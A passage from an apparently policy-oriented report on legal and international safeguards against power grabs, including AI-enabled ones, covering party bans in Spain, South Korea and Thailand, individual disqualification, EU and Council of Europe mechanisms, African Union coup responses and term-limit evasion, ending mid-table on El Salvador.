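The evidence was stronger in *Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain* (2009), a European Court of Human Rights case. Spain's Supreme Court had dissolved two Basque separatist parties in 2003 for supporting ETA, an armed group that had killed more than 800 people. A 2002 statute listed the conduct that could lead to dissolution, such as excusing terrorism. Demonstrators had chanted support for ETA at a march led by Batasuna's leaders, and towns that the parties ran had made ETA members honorary citizens. The parties objected that much of this was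 lawful speech and that the statute offered no milder penalty. The European court upheld the ban and accepted that a refusal to condemn killings could be part of the evidence. Spain left other separatist parties alone, which supports its claim that it was acting against violence, not independence.

Baraník (2025) notes in *Political party bans* that Spain's Constitutional Court rejects militant democracy as a model. In the court's view, the state cannot suppress a party for its aims if the party pursues them by democratic means.

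The Venice Commission sets a stricter standard for party bans than the European Court of Human Rights. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the Prohibition and Dissolution of Political Parties and Analogous Measures*, a state may ban only parties that advocate violence or use it to overthrow the constitutional order, and it should first consider milder measures. The 2020 *Guidelines on Political Party Regulation*, from the Venice Commission and OSCE/ODIHR, also require that an independent court always make the decision. Neither document is binding. Banning Refah would be doubtful under the violence standard, and Germany's test, which doesn't require violence, would be too loose.

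Banned parties tend to return under new names. The Venice Commission's *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) examined a Moldovan law that allows courts to dissolve a successor party after comparing its leaders, money, ideology and structure with those of the banned party. The commission found these criteria objective, but warned that if meeting any one of them were enough to dissolve a party, the authorities could use the law against legitimate parties.

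### South Korea's Unified Progressive Party

South Korea added a party-ban clause to its constitution in 1960, largely to protect parties. The authorities had cancelled one party's registration in 1958 and executed its leader the following year. Under the new clause, the government had to persuade a court before it could ban a party.

No government used the procedure until November 2013, when President Park Geun-hye's cabinet applied to dissolve the Unified Progressive Party. This left-wing party had won 10 percent of the party-list vote in 2012. One of its members of parliament, Lee Seok-ki, had told about 130 supporters to prepare for war with North Korea, and some of them had discussed sabotaging telephone and fuel facilities.

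In December 2014 the Constitutional Court dissolved the party by eight votes to one. It also took away the party's five seats, although no statute provided for this. The majority held that a leading faction secretly wanted North Korean-style socialism. The dissenting judge, Kim Yi-su, objected that the court was attributing a small group's views to tens of thousands of members.

A month later the Supreme Court upheld Lee's nine-year sentence for inciting insurrection but acquitted him of conspiracy, because it found no agreed plan. Criminal law had already dealt with the most dangerous person, which makes the ban look excessive. In 2025 the leader of the governing Democratic Party proposed letting parliament, as well as the government, seek a party's dissolution. He was targeting the party of the president who had declared martial law in 2024.

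### Thailand

Thai courts have repeatedly dissolved the country's most popular parties.

| Party and year of dissolution | Seats at its last valid election | Ground | Leaders banned | Successor's next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai Rak Thai, 2007 | About 375 of 500 | Paying small parties to stand | 111, for 5 years | 233 of 480 seats |
| People's Power, 2008 | 233 of 480 | Vote buying by one executive | 37, for 5 years | 265 of 500 seats |
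| Future Forward, 2020 | 81 of 500 | A loan from its founder | 16, for 10 years | 151 of 500 seats |
| Move Forward, 2024 | 151 of 500 | Trying to amend the royal insult law | 11, for 10 years | Second place |

Thai Rak Thai was the party of Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra. The opposition boycotted an election in April 2006, and unopposed candidates needed votes from 20 percent of the electorate to win. Judges later found that senior Thai Rak Thai figures had paid tiny parties to compete so that this rule would not apply. The army overthrew Thaksin that September, replaced the Constitutional Court with a tribunal, and decreed that executives of a dissolved party would lose their political rights for five years. In May 2007 the tribunal dissolved the party and, by six votes to three, applied the new penalty to all 111 executives for conduct that predated the decree. The offence was serious,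 but most of the executives had no proven part in it.

Future Forward, a new party that wanted to reduce the army's role in politics, borrowed about 191 million baht, then roughly $6 million, from its founder, Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit. Thai law did not expressly forbid parties from borrowing, but the Constitutional Court held by seven votes to two that the loan was an illegal benefit that exceeded the limit for donations. Most of the party's remaining members of parliament joined Move Forward.

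In 2023 Move Forward won more than 14 million votes, 38 percent of the party-list vote. It had promised to amend Section 112 of the criminal code, which punishes insults to the royal family with up to 15 years in prison. Its proposals would have shortened sentences and let only the royal household file complaints. Senators appointed by the former junta kept the party's candidate, Pita Limjaroenrat, from becoming prime minister.

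In January 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Move Forward Party's campaign to amend Section 112 was an attempt to overthrow the constitutional monarchy. The Election Commission then asked the court to dissolve the party. According to Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2024), the commission filed this request without first letting the party answer the allegations. The Bangkok Post's *Court dissolves Move Forward Party* reported that the court declined to hear oral testimony because it considered its January conclusions binding. On 7 August the court dissolved the party, unanimously on one ground and by eight votes to one on another.

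The party's 142 other members of parliament had 60 days to find a new party, and they regrouped as the People's Party. It finished second in the election of February 2026, behind the conservative Bhumjaithai party of Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul. *The Anatomy of the Bhumjaithai System* (Lohatepanont, 2026) counts Anutin's government among the most dominant elected governments of the past 20 years. In September the Constitutional Court dismissed a challenge to the election over ballot secrecy (Reuters, *Thai court dismisses petition challenging legality of 2026 election*, 2026).

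A case over the same bill now also threatens the successor party. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court opened an ethics trial of 44 current and former politicians who had backed the bill in 2021. Ten are sitting members of parliament, including the People's Party's leader, Natthaphong Ruengpanyawut. AFP's *Thai opposition leader goes on trial over royal insult law* (2026) reports that the defendants could be banned from political office for life and from voting for ten years. *Courts against reform* (2026), from the campaigning blog Political Prisoners in Thailand, reports that an investigator for the anti-corruption commission, which brought the case, conceded in August that no law expressly makes proposing legislation an offence. The court aims to finish hearing evidence by March 2027, according to the Thai news site SpringNews (2026).

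### What made the abuse possible

The Thai judges wrote, much as European judges do, that dissolving a party must be strict, careful and proportionate, but the statute they applied left little room for this. Section 92 of Thailand's party law, reproduced with the ruling (Constitutional Court of Thailand, 2024), covers any action that "may be adverse" to democracy with the king as head of state, even without violence or a likely threat. If the court finds credible evidence of such action, it must dissolve the party and bar its executives from standing for election, regardless of what each of them did. Germany's test would not cover Move Forward, the party in the Thai case, because that test protects democracy rather than a particular law.

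The appointment of judges mattered at least as much as the legal text. Junta-appointed lawmakers approved both the election commissioners who accused Move Forward and the judges who dissolved it. Better wording would have given those judges fewer grounds for dissolving the party, but the case over Future Forward's loan suggests that they could have found another. The courts have also been inconsistent. In 2010 the Constitutional Court dismissed a case against the Democrats, Thaksin's main rivals, because the Election Commission had missed a deadline. Politicians other than reformers have been punished too. In June 2026 the Supreme Court barred Supachai Phosu, a former deputy speaker from Bhumjaithai, from elections for life over encroachment on forest land.

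Legislators who want to stop AI-enabled power grabs could easily repeat the vague wording. A law against using AI in ways that "may endanger democracy" would let a captured court dissolve almost any party, since parties use AI to write leaflets and find voters. The law should list specific acts, such as secretly taking control of armed systems, and punish only the people who took part in them.

### Votes, violence and successors

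Critics often predict that bans backfire. Baraník reports that ban proceedings have often given marginal parties publicity and let them pose as martyrs. The best measurement concerns a milder step than a ban, a Dutch court's decision in 2009 to have the anti-Islam politician Geert Wilders prosecuted for hate speech. Van Spanje and de Vreese (2015) estimated that the decision raised support for his party by one to five percentage points among voters who moderately favoured the assimilation of minorities.

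Tim Bale (2007) compared Turkey, Spain and Belgium and concluded that bans had not turned out as badly as critics usually expect. In Belgium, the far-right Vlaams Blok renamed itself in 2004 after courts convicted organizations linked to it of racism. It had just won 24 percent of the vote in the Flemish election. The renamed party fell to 6 percent by 2014, mostly because voters moved to a more moderate nationalist party, but recovered to 23 percent in 2024.

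Batasuna's history is the most encouraging. Its political heirs rejected ETA's violence, and in 2012 Spain's Constitutional Court let them register a new party, Sortu. ETA stopped its attacks in 2011 and disbanded in 2018. The ban probably helped by making violence politically damaging for the politicians, but police had also arrested much of ETA's leadership. In Algeria, the army cancelled an election that the Islamic Salvation Front was winning, the authorities banned the party in 1992, and a civil war killed more than 100,000 people. Nobody can separate the effect of that ban from the effect of cancelling the election.

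Turkey's ban on Refah can be used to argue for or against party bans. Former Refah politicians, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded a party that accepted secular rule and won the 2002 election. The ban may have moderated them, but Erdoğan later weakened the courts and the press far more than Refah had, so any moderating effect was temporary.

Few large parties have been banned, and the countries that banned them are very different, so these cases can't establish an average effect. Governments also choose whom to ban and when, so a party's later decline may have begun before the ban. The evidence doesn't support a confident prediction about whether a ban will work.

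### Plotters without a party

Parties have to recruit members and tell voters something about their aims, and judges rely on those statements as evidence. An official, commander or company leader attempting an AI-enabled power grab needs neither members nor voters, so he may leave no such evidence. Interim measures could speed up action against a party, but the Venice Commission accepts them only in narrowly defined and truly exceptional circumstances, and they would not apply to a plotter without a party.

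Several other legal tools apply to individuals or organizations. Most have been slow.

| Tool | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualification in the US | Couy Griffin, a county commissioner, after the Capitol attack | 20 months |
| Disqualification in Brazil | Jair Bolsonaro, after a speech to ambassadors | 11 months |
| Forfeiture of rights in Germany | Otto Ernst Remer, after the government applied | 8 years, and the application failed |
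| Association ban in Germany | The publisher of the magazine *Compact* | Immediate, but a court suspended it after a month |
| Dismissal for disloyalty in Germany | Dorothea Vogt, a communist teacher | 5 years |

Section 3 of the US Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, bars people from office if they swore to support the Constitution and then took part in an insurrection. Colorado's Supreme Court used it in December 2023 to keep Donald Trump off a primary ballot because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Trump v. Anderson* (2024). All nine justices agreed that a single state can't disqualify a presidential candidate, and five added that Congress must first pass a law to enforce the rule. A president's allies in Congress can therefore prevent enforcement by not passing one. States can still apply the rule to their own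 officials, as a New Mexico court did to Griffin. But it applies only after an insurrection, and only to people who took an oath, which excludes most company leaders.

Brazil can bar politicians from elections for abuse of office, even without an insurrection. In July 2022 President Bolsonaro summoned foreign ambassadors and used state television to make baseless claims about the voting machines. In June 2023 the Superior Electoral Court voted five to two to bar him from elections until 2030 for abusing his office. The ruling kept him from running in 2026, but it came months after he had left the presidency and his supporters had stormed government buildings in Brasília. Disqualification can't stop an attempt already under way, though it can stop a failed plotter from trying again through an election.

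Article 18 of Germany's Basic Law looks better suited to individuals than party bans do. The Constitutional Court can declare that someone who abuses rights such as free speech, assembly or property to fight the democratic order has forfeited them. It can also bar that person from voting, standing for election and holding public office. Governments have applied four times, and all four applications failed. The article is also a poor fit for a commander, because control of an army's drones is not a basic right he could forfeit. Property is one of the rights covered, so the court could in theory restrict a company owner, but it is unlikely to do so within days.

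Germany's interior minister does not need a court's permission to ban an association that fights the constitutional order, and the ban can take effect the same day. The law also covers companies. In July 2024 the minister banned the company behind *Compact*, a far-right magazine. The Federal Administrative Court suspended the ban that August and annulled it in June 2025, because the company's unconstitutional statements did not yet dominate its activity. The minister could use the same power to close an AI company whose leader was preparing a coup, if the ministry found out in time and the company's systems obeyed the ban. But because the executive holds this power, a head of government planning a self-coup could use it against a company that refused to help.

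Officials and soldiers owe a duty of loyalty, and the state can act against those who breach it even if they have committed no crime. Article 11 of the European Convention expressly permits lawful restrictions on the freedom of association of soldiers, police and officials. But in 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that Germany's dismissal of Vogt, a teacher who had done nothing wrong in her classroom, was disproportionate. Since April 2024 German federal agencies have been able to dismiss civil servants without suing them first. A minister can relieve a general of command within minutes, faster than any court, but this power offers no protection if the minister is part of the plot. Loyalty rules can also help a leader remove people who might refuse his orders. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by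 emergency decree.

Ordinary criminal law has a better record of acting in time. In December 2022 German police arrested 25 people, including former soldiers and a former AfD member of parliament, over a plan to storm the Bundestag. Investigators had been able to watch a network whose members recruited widely and talked a great deal. A plot in which AI does most of the work would give investigators fewer people to watch.

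Article 20(4) of Germany's Basic Law, added in 1968 along with emergency powers, gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, "if no other remedy is available". They can use this right without waiting for an institution to act. An engineer could rely on it to cut the power to drones surrounding parliament. However, he would have to judge the situation alone, and if a court later disagreed, he would have committed sabotage. If the coup succeeded, no court would be free to acquit him. The right is therefore most useful for reassuring people in advance if they can still physically reach the machines. AI could leave very few such people, and a rule like the US order against company off-switches would remove some of the rest.

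A tool for stopping fast seizures of power should restrict people's access to machines, not their political rights. At the request of the ombudsman or opposition leaders, a judge who is always on call could suspend a named person's control of specified armed systems for 72 hours. The constitutional court would then confirm or lift the order. A mistaken order would not take away anyone's vote, seat or party, though it could weaken a defence against a real attack. To keep a plotter from exploiting the procedure, the judge should be able to switch systems off but not hand them to someone else. The procedure would depend on suppliers building in the switch beforehand and on someone noticing the plot.

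## Anchoring safeguards in international law

A leader who plans a self-coup may have appointed the judges, prosecutors and ombudsmen who are supposed to stop him. A treaty brings in foreign judges and governments that he can't dismiss. If parliament repeals a safeguard that a treaty also requires, the state is still obliged to the other parties to maintain it, because under international law a country can't use its own legislation to justify breaking a treaty. The leader can withdraw the country from the treaty, usually after a notice period, or keep it in and risk adverse judgments, lost money and perhaps lost voting rights.

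An outside court can sometimes make a government reverse a law. In 2018 Poland's Law and Justice government lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which affected more than a third of them. That October the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law, and by the end of the year Poland had reinstated the judges. The government had already taken over the Constitutional Tribunal, so no domestic court could have forced it to do so.

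### Article 7 of the EU Treaty

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets EU governments suspend a member's rights, including its vote in the Council, for breaching the EU's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. The accused state has no vote at any stage, which leaves 26 governments to vote.

| Decision | Who can propose it | Governments that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| There is a clear risk of a serious breach | Nine governments, the European Parliament or the European Commission | 21 of 26 (four fifths) |
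| There is a serious and persistent breach | Nine governments or the Commission | All 26 |
| The state loses certain rights | Follows from the second decision | 19 of 26, with 65% of their population |

Parliament must also consent to the first two decisions, by two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. Six governments can block the first decision, and one can block the second.

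The Commission started the procedure against Poland in 2017, and Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. Parliament voted 448 to 197 with 48 abstentions, which reaches two thirds only if abstentions are left out. Hungary challenged leaving them out in court and lost.

The Council never voted on either case. Viktor Orbán had promised to veto sanctions against Poland, and Poland's government protected Hungary in return. When that government lost power in 2023, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, took over this role. The first decision carries no penalty, so the other governments had little reason to fight over it when they knew the second would fail. By November 2025, ministers had held nine formal hearings on Hungary, and the EU's justice commissioner reported "no progress" on most of the concerns (bne IntelliNews, *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article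 7 procedure*).

Poland's Article 7 case ended in 2024, after Donald Tusk's coalition replaced Law and Justice. Hungary's is still open, although Péter Magyar has governed since May 2026. To withdraw it, the European Parliament needs a two-thirds majority, or 480 votes if all 719 members take part, as Genovese's *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (2026) explains. Tineke Strik, the Green member in charge of the file, has a checklist that includes repealing a law that restricts children's access to material on homosexuality. In September the Hungarian government had not announced plans to repeal it. By December the Socialists were demanding more reforms, and the question had become linked to the European Parliament's mid-term distribution of posts, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026).

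A treaty on AI safeguards should not copy the unanimity rule, because two governments that have both seized power could protect each other. But governments chose unanimity because each feared the others might use the procedure against it, and many would probably refuse to sign a treaty without that protection.

### Freezing EU money

The EU's 2020 conditionality regulation gives no single government a veto. The Commission proposes a measure, and the Council adopts it by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. But the regulation applies only to breaches of the rule of law that affect the EU's budget or financial interests, or seriously risk doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation, and the Court of Justice upheld it in February 2022, partly because it protects the budget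 and does not punish breaches as such.

In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's cohesion funds, which support poorer regions, over public procurement, conflicts of interest and weak action against corruption. The Commission had proposed €7.5 billion, but governments agreed on the lower figure in a deal in which Hungary stopped blocking €18 billion in aid to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax. The EU froze much more under other rules, including money from its pandemic recovery fund. The total reached about €18 billion, or 9 percent of Hungary's economic output in 2024.

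A year later the Commission released €10.2 billion because Hungary had passed a judicial reform. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) noted that the release came on the eve of a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block decisions on Ukraine. Parliament challenged the release in the Court of Justice, according to Eunews. The €6.3 billion stayed frozen, and Hungary permanently lost the first €1.04 billion of it when a deadline passed at the end of 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that this had never happened to a member state before. Only €4.2 billion was left to release in 2026, which suggests that a similar amount expired a year after the first.

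Members of the European Parliament thought the EU had been too soft on Hungary. In a 2025 report, the Civil Liberties Committee complained that Hungary was getting around the restrictions, according to the Parliament's *Hungary’s rule of law crisis is deepening, Civil Liberties Committee MEPs warn*. Agence Europe's *European Parliament deplores deteriorating situation in Hungary over respect for fundamental values* records that the full Parliament adopted the report by 415 votes to 193 but rejected an amendment calling for a freeze on up to 100 percent of Hungary's funds.

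Magyar reached a deal with the Commission on 29 May 2026, less than seven weeks after winning the election. It covered €10 billion from the recovery fund and €6.4 billion in cohesion funds. The money depended on Hungary meeting 27 binding conditions by 31 August, and EU officials told reporters that missing any of them would mean no funding, according to DW. The Law Society of Ireland's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026) reported that in September Hungary notified the Commission that it had also corrected the problems behind the 2022 suspension. The Council ended that suspension on 13 October and released the €4.2 billion. By then Hungary had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, by its government's count in Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026).

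### Did the money or the voters change Hungary?

While its EU money was frozen, Orbán's government set up an anti-corruption body called the Integrity Authority and gave judges more influence over the running of the courts. It would hardly have done either without the prospect of payment. Poland's Law and Justice government made similar concessions. In July 2022 it abolished a chamber that disciplined judges, after the Court of Justice had fined it €1 million a day and while the EU was holding back its recovery money. But it replaced the chamber with another body that critics thought only slightly more independent. Both governments made concessions on less important matters and kept control of the institutions that mattered most to them.

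The larger changes followed elections. Magyar boasted that "three weeks was enough" to achieve what Orbán had not managed in three years, according to Euronews (2026). The amount of money on offer had not grown, so the change of government is the better explanation. Newsday also credited Tisza's supermajority, which let it pass deep reforms quickly. In Poland, the Commission unblocked up to €137 billion within three months of Tusk taking office, based mostly on a plan, because the president could still veto the laws.

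The EU funds may also have helped Magyar win. Hungary's economy had stagnated for years, and he campaigned against corruption and promised to bring the funds home, as *EU to unlock 16 bn euros for Hungary as Magyar presses reforms* noted. That promise was more believable from him than from Orbán. Nobody can say how many votes it brought him, since inflation and corruption scandals also hurt the government. The 27 conditions then shaped what the new government did first and how fast.

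The most plausible reading is that the freeze on EU funds made Orbán's rule more expensive and gave his opponents a good argument, and that voters then removed him. If so, freezing funds depends on an election that the opposition can still win, and a ruler who used AI surveillance to break up the opposition could put up with the loss. Freezing funds also works only on countries that receive them, and it would do little to a rich state that pays in more than it gets out.

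Another difficulty is that the regulation applies only when EU money is at risk. The Council could act against a leader who abolished independent prosecutors, because that would endanger EU funds. It could not act against him for repealing a cap on the number of armed drones one person may command, since the repeal would not affect the EU's budget.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 states separate from the EU, opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI and democracy. Article 5 comes closest to a rule against AI-enabled power grabs. It requires each party to have measures that "seek to ensure" that AI systems are not used to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers and judicial independence. It also covers people's fair access to public debate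 and their ability to form opinions freely. The article requires only an attempt, so a government whose measures failed completely could still argue that it had complied.

Other articles require continuing risk assessment and remedies for people whose human rights an AI system has seriously affected. Governments must also consider banning particular uses, but each decides for itself whether to do so.

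The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government has to address the risks but may choose how, and it declares its choice when it signs or ratifies. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* differ widely. Norway will apply the convention's main obligations directly to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". An AI company head who planned a power grab would therefore face very different rules in different countries.

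No court enforces the convention. Parties report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each party must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, but a government attempting a self-coup could take control of that body. A party can leave by giving three months' notice, and its withdrawal takes effect at the start of the month after the notice period ends.

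The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel, but only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May. The convention takes effect three months or slightly more after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five come from Council of Europe member states, according to the website of Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states such as Norway or Ukraine.

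### AI turned on a country's own people

Whether the convention would cover a government's use of AI against its own population depends on which part of the government used it. Police who tracked protesters with AI would normally be covered. If an intelligence agency ranked citizens by political loyalty, the government could invoke the exemption for activities that protect national security. That exemption comes with the understanding that such activities respect human-rights law and democratic institutions, so other parties could object that the ranking doesn't qualify, but there would be no judge to settle the dispute.

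The exclusion for national defence is broader, because it takes defence matters out of the convention altogether, without repeating the condition about democratic institutions. A president who ordered armed drones to surround a parliament would call it defence, although it is not defence in any ordinary sense. The EU's ratification helps little, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

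The European Convention on Human Rights offers more protection, although it dates from 1950. Individuals can bring cases to its court, and the convention contains no general exemption for armies or intelligence agencies. A government may suspend some of the rights in a war or public emergency, as Turkey did for two years after the failed coup of 2016, but the court can review whether the emergency justified the measures.

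The European Court of Human Rights dealt directly with AI surveillance in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro in 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested protester. The judges concluded that the police had used facial recognition to identify him from pictures posted online and then to find him in the metro. They held unanimously that this violated his privacy and that his conviction violated his freedom of expression. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights by the time they ruled, almost four years after his arrest.

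### How the African Union treats coups

The African Union suspends governments that take power unconstitutionally, and it acts much faster than the EU. Its Peace and Security Council has 15 members, who decide by consensus or, if they can't reach one, by a two-thirds majority. A state whose case is under discussion can't vote. Soldiers overthrew Niger's president on 26 July 2023, and the Union announced the country's suspension on 22 August. Gabon had a coup later that August, and the Union suspended it the next day.

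Some coups have failed soon after a quick suspension. When the presidential guard seized power in Burkina Faso in September 2015, the African Union suspended the country within two days, and the coup collapsed within a week. Protesters and loyal army units deserve most of the credit, since the guard had more to fear from them than from suspension.

Other suspensions have not brought the old government back. The general who led Gabon's coup won a presidential election in April 2025 with about 95 percent of the vote. The African Union readmitted the country that month, although the Union's own charter on democracy bars people who seize power from standing in the election meant to restore democratic order. The Union did not suspend Chad in 2021, when the army installed the dead president's son.

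The charter also covers self-coups. It treats an incumbent's refusal to leave after losing an election as unconstitutional, along with any constitutional amendment that violates the principles of democratic change of government. The Union has rarely used the rule on amendments. In 2020 Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, had a new constitution adopted and then won a third term that the old one had forbidden. The Union took no action against him, but it suspended Guinea within days when soldiers overthrew him in September 2021. It did not suspend Tunisia after President Kais Saied froze parliament in July 2021 while soldiers blocked its gates.

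In these cases, presidents are judging other presidents, which probably explains much of the difference. A coup by soldiers is also easier to recognize. An AI-enabled self-coup might involve no soldiers in the streets and leave the same leader in office, so a treaty should name events that outsiders can verify, such as a missed election or the closing of parliament.

### Ignoring a treaty or leaving it

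A government strong enough to seize power at home may also disregard its promises abroad, as Russia did for years before it left the Council of Europe. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights. Russia stopped paying its contributions in 2017, and the assembly restored the rights in 2019. A 2015 Russian law allowed the country's Constitutional Court to block rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and in 2017 that court blocked an award of almost €1.9 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

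The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a day after Russia announced that it was leaving. The human-rights convention continued to bind Russia until 16 September, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). In June, Russia passed a law against carrying out any judgment that became final after 15 March. Russians therefore had a right to complain about what happened during those six months, but no realistic hope of a remedy while the government lasted.

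Defenders of treaties answer that leaving is a public signal and takes time.

| Treaty | Notice | A government that used it |
|---|---|---|
| AI convention | Three to four months | None, not yet in force |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Six months | Greece, 1969 |
| Statute of the International Criminal Court | One year | Philippines, 2018 |
| Treaty of the West African bloc ECOWAS | One year | Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, 2024 |
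| EU Treaty | Up to two years, unless extended | United Kingdom, 2017 |

A withdrawal is most informative when a leader's intentions are still unclear. A president who gives notice of leaving a treaty on automated force shows voters, officers and foreign governments that he wants to be free of it, perhaps while they can still stop him. In Russia and Greece, these groups learned almost nothing new from the withdrawal. Greece's military rulers withdrew in December 1969, just before other governments could suspend them, after more than two years in power.

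A delay before a state can leave a treaty is useful mainly because people remain responsible for what they did before the exit. President Rodrigo Duterte took the Philippines out of the International Criminal Court after it began examining killings in his war on drugs. The court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member, and in March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague. He had left office by then, and his family had fallen out with his successor, so domestic politics also mattered. Still, an officer deciding whether to help with a coup might take Duterte's arrest into account.

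A notice period for leaving a treaty does not stop a fast seizure of power, because the plotter can break the treaty without leaving it first. He could take control in a weekend and deal with the foreign judges afterwards. The notice period gives more protection against a leader who prepares slowly and wants each step to look lawful.

Drafters can use domestic law to make it harder for a leader to leave a treaty quietly. In February 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government withdrew its notice. The US National Defense Authorization Act for 2024 forbids the president to withdraw the country from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. A constitution could require the same majority for leaving a treaty as for repealing the safeguard it supports,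 so that neither route is easier for a leader.

Most countries buy their advanced chips, cloud computing and AI models from abroad, so a treaty could also require suppliers in the other member states to stop deliveries and software authorizations for armed systems as soon as a government gave notice of withdrawal or closed its parliament. A leader plotting a power grab could not replace these suppliers' engineers the way he could replace his own generals. The threat of a cutoff would be serious for a medium-sized state, though a cutoff could also leave that state's army without support during a war. The threat would be weakest against the United States and China, whose leaders could order much of what they need from domestic companies.

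## Testing whether entrenched rules hold against people in power

Presidential term limits are the best test so far of whether a constitution can restrain a leader who wants to keep power. They are easy to understand, many countries have them, and each one takes effect on a known date.

### Term limits since 2000

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, examined 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's last permitted term ran out between 2000 and 2018. About a third of these presidents tried to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried. Of the 60 attempts, 40 succeeded.

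| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Having a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president hoped to control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

Each of these presidents looked for a legal route rather than simply ignoring the constitution. A head of government planning an AI-enabled self-coup would probably do the same, so drafters should worry about reinterpretation as much as open defiance.

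The success rates don't show which method works best, because presidents choose methods that suit their strength. All 16 attempts to abolish term limits succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add one more term failed. Abolition is the bigger change, but Versteeg and colleagues think only the most powerful presidents attempt it.

Only Colombia's court stopped a president, though Niger's tried. In 30 percent of the cases where the president succeeded, courts helped, as they did in Honduras and Bolivia. When attempts to amend the constitution failed, popular resistance was usually the reason. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned down the parliament building before legislators could vote.

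These figures probably understate what courts and constitutions achieve, since a president who expects to lose in court may never try. They also don't prove that protest is the stronger remedy, because people may be more willing to protest against a president who is already weak.

### Amendment rules, lifespans and rights

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton asked whether difficult amendment rules make amendments rarer. They found that a country's "amendment culture", which they measured by how often the country had amended its previous constitution, predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does.

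That measure is weakened by the fact that many countries copy the old amendment procedure into their new constitution, so a similar rate of change may reflect the same rule rather than the same culture. Tarabar and Young (2020), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, also found that the earlier rate was no longer a reliable predictor once they accounted for how individualistic a society is and how much it dislikes uncertainty. A count of all amendments is also weak evidence of how well a threshold protects against a power grab, because most amendments have nothing to do with one.

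Entrenchment also fails if the whole constitution is replaced or suspended. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 constitutional systems since 1789. Governments had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82. Only half of constitutions last more than 19 years, according to a summary of *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same researchers.

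They found that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend and when their adoption had broad legitimacy. Like Dixon and Landau, they think a leader who can't loosen existing limits by amendment or interpretation has more reason to replace the constitution. Replacement is a bigger danger to a safeguard than amendment because it usually changes more of the text. Across 92 features of the texts, the correlation between a new constitution and its predecessor was 0.53, compared with 0.98 between an amended constitution and its earlier version.

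This is a reason to entrench only a small core, but the evidence is only correlational. Countries with calm politics may find it easier both to agree on amendments and to keep their constitutions. The US Constitution is short and hard to amend, yet it has survived since 1789. A constitution's survival also doesn't show that it restrained people in power. Chile's 1980 constitution, written under Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, outlasted his rule.

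In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compared six political rights across 186 countries to see which written rights change how governments behave. Governments respected the rights to form unions and political parties better where the constitution contained them. They found no such pattern for rights that people mostly exercise alone, such as free speech. They attribute the difference to unions and parties having members, money and a reason to defend the rights they depend on.

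Causation could run the other way, since a country with strong unions is more likely to write union rights into its constitution. Still, the explanation is plausible and gives another reason to let an ombudsman, as well as individuals, defend an AI safeguard in court.

### El Salvador, 2021 to 2025

El Salvador's constitution barred presidents from serving consecutive terms and made the principle of alternation of power unamendable. It required citizens to rise up if this principle was violated. Other amendments needed approval from two successive legislatures, with a two-thirds majority in the second. President Nayib Bukele's party won two thirds of the legislative seats in February 2021 and removed these protections in stages.

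| Date | What happened | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2021 | On its first day, the new assembly dismissed all five constitutional judges and the attorney general, with 64 of 84 votes | Independent interpretation |
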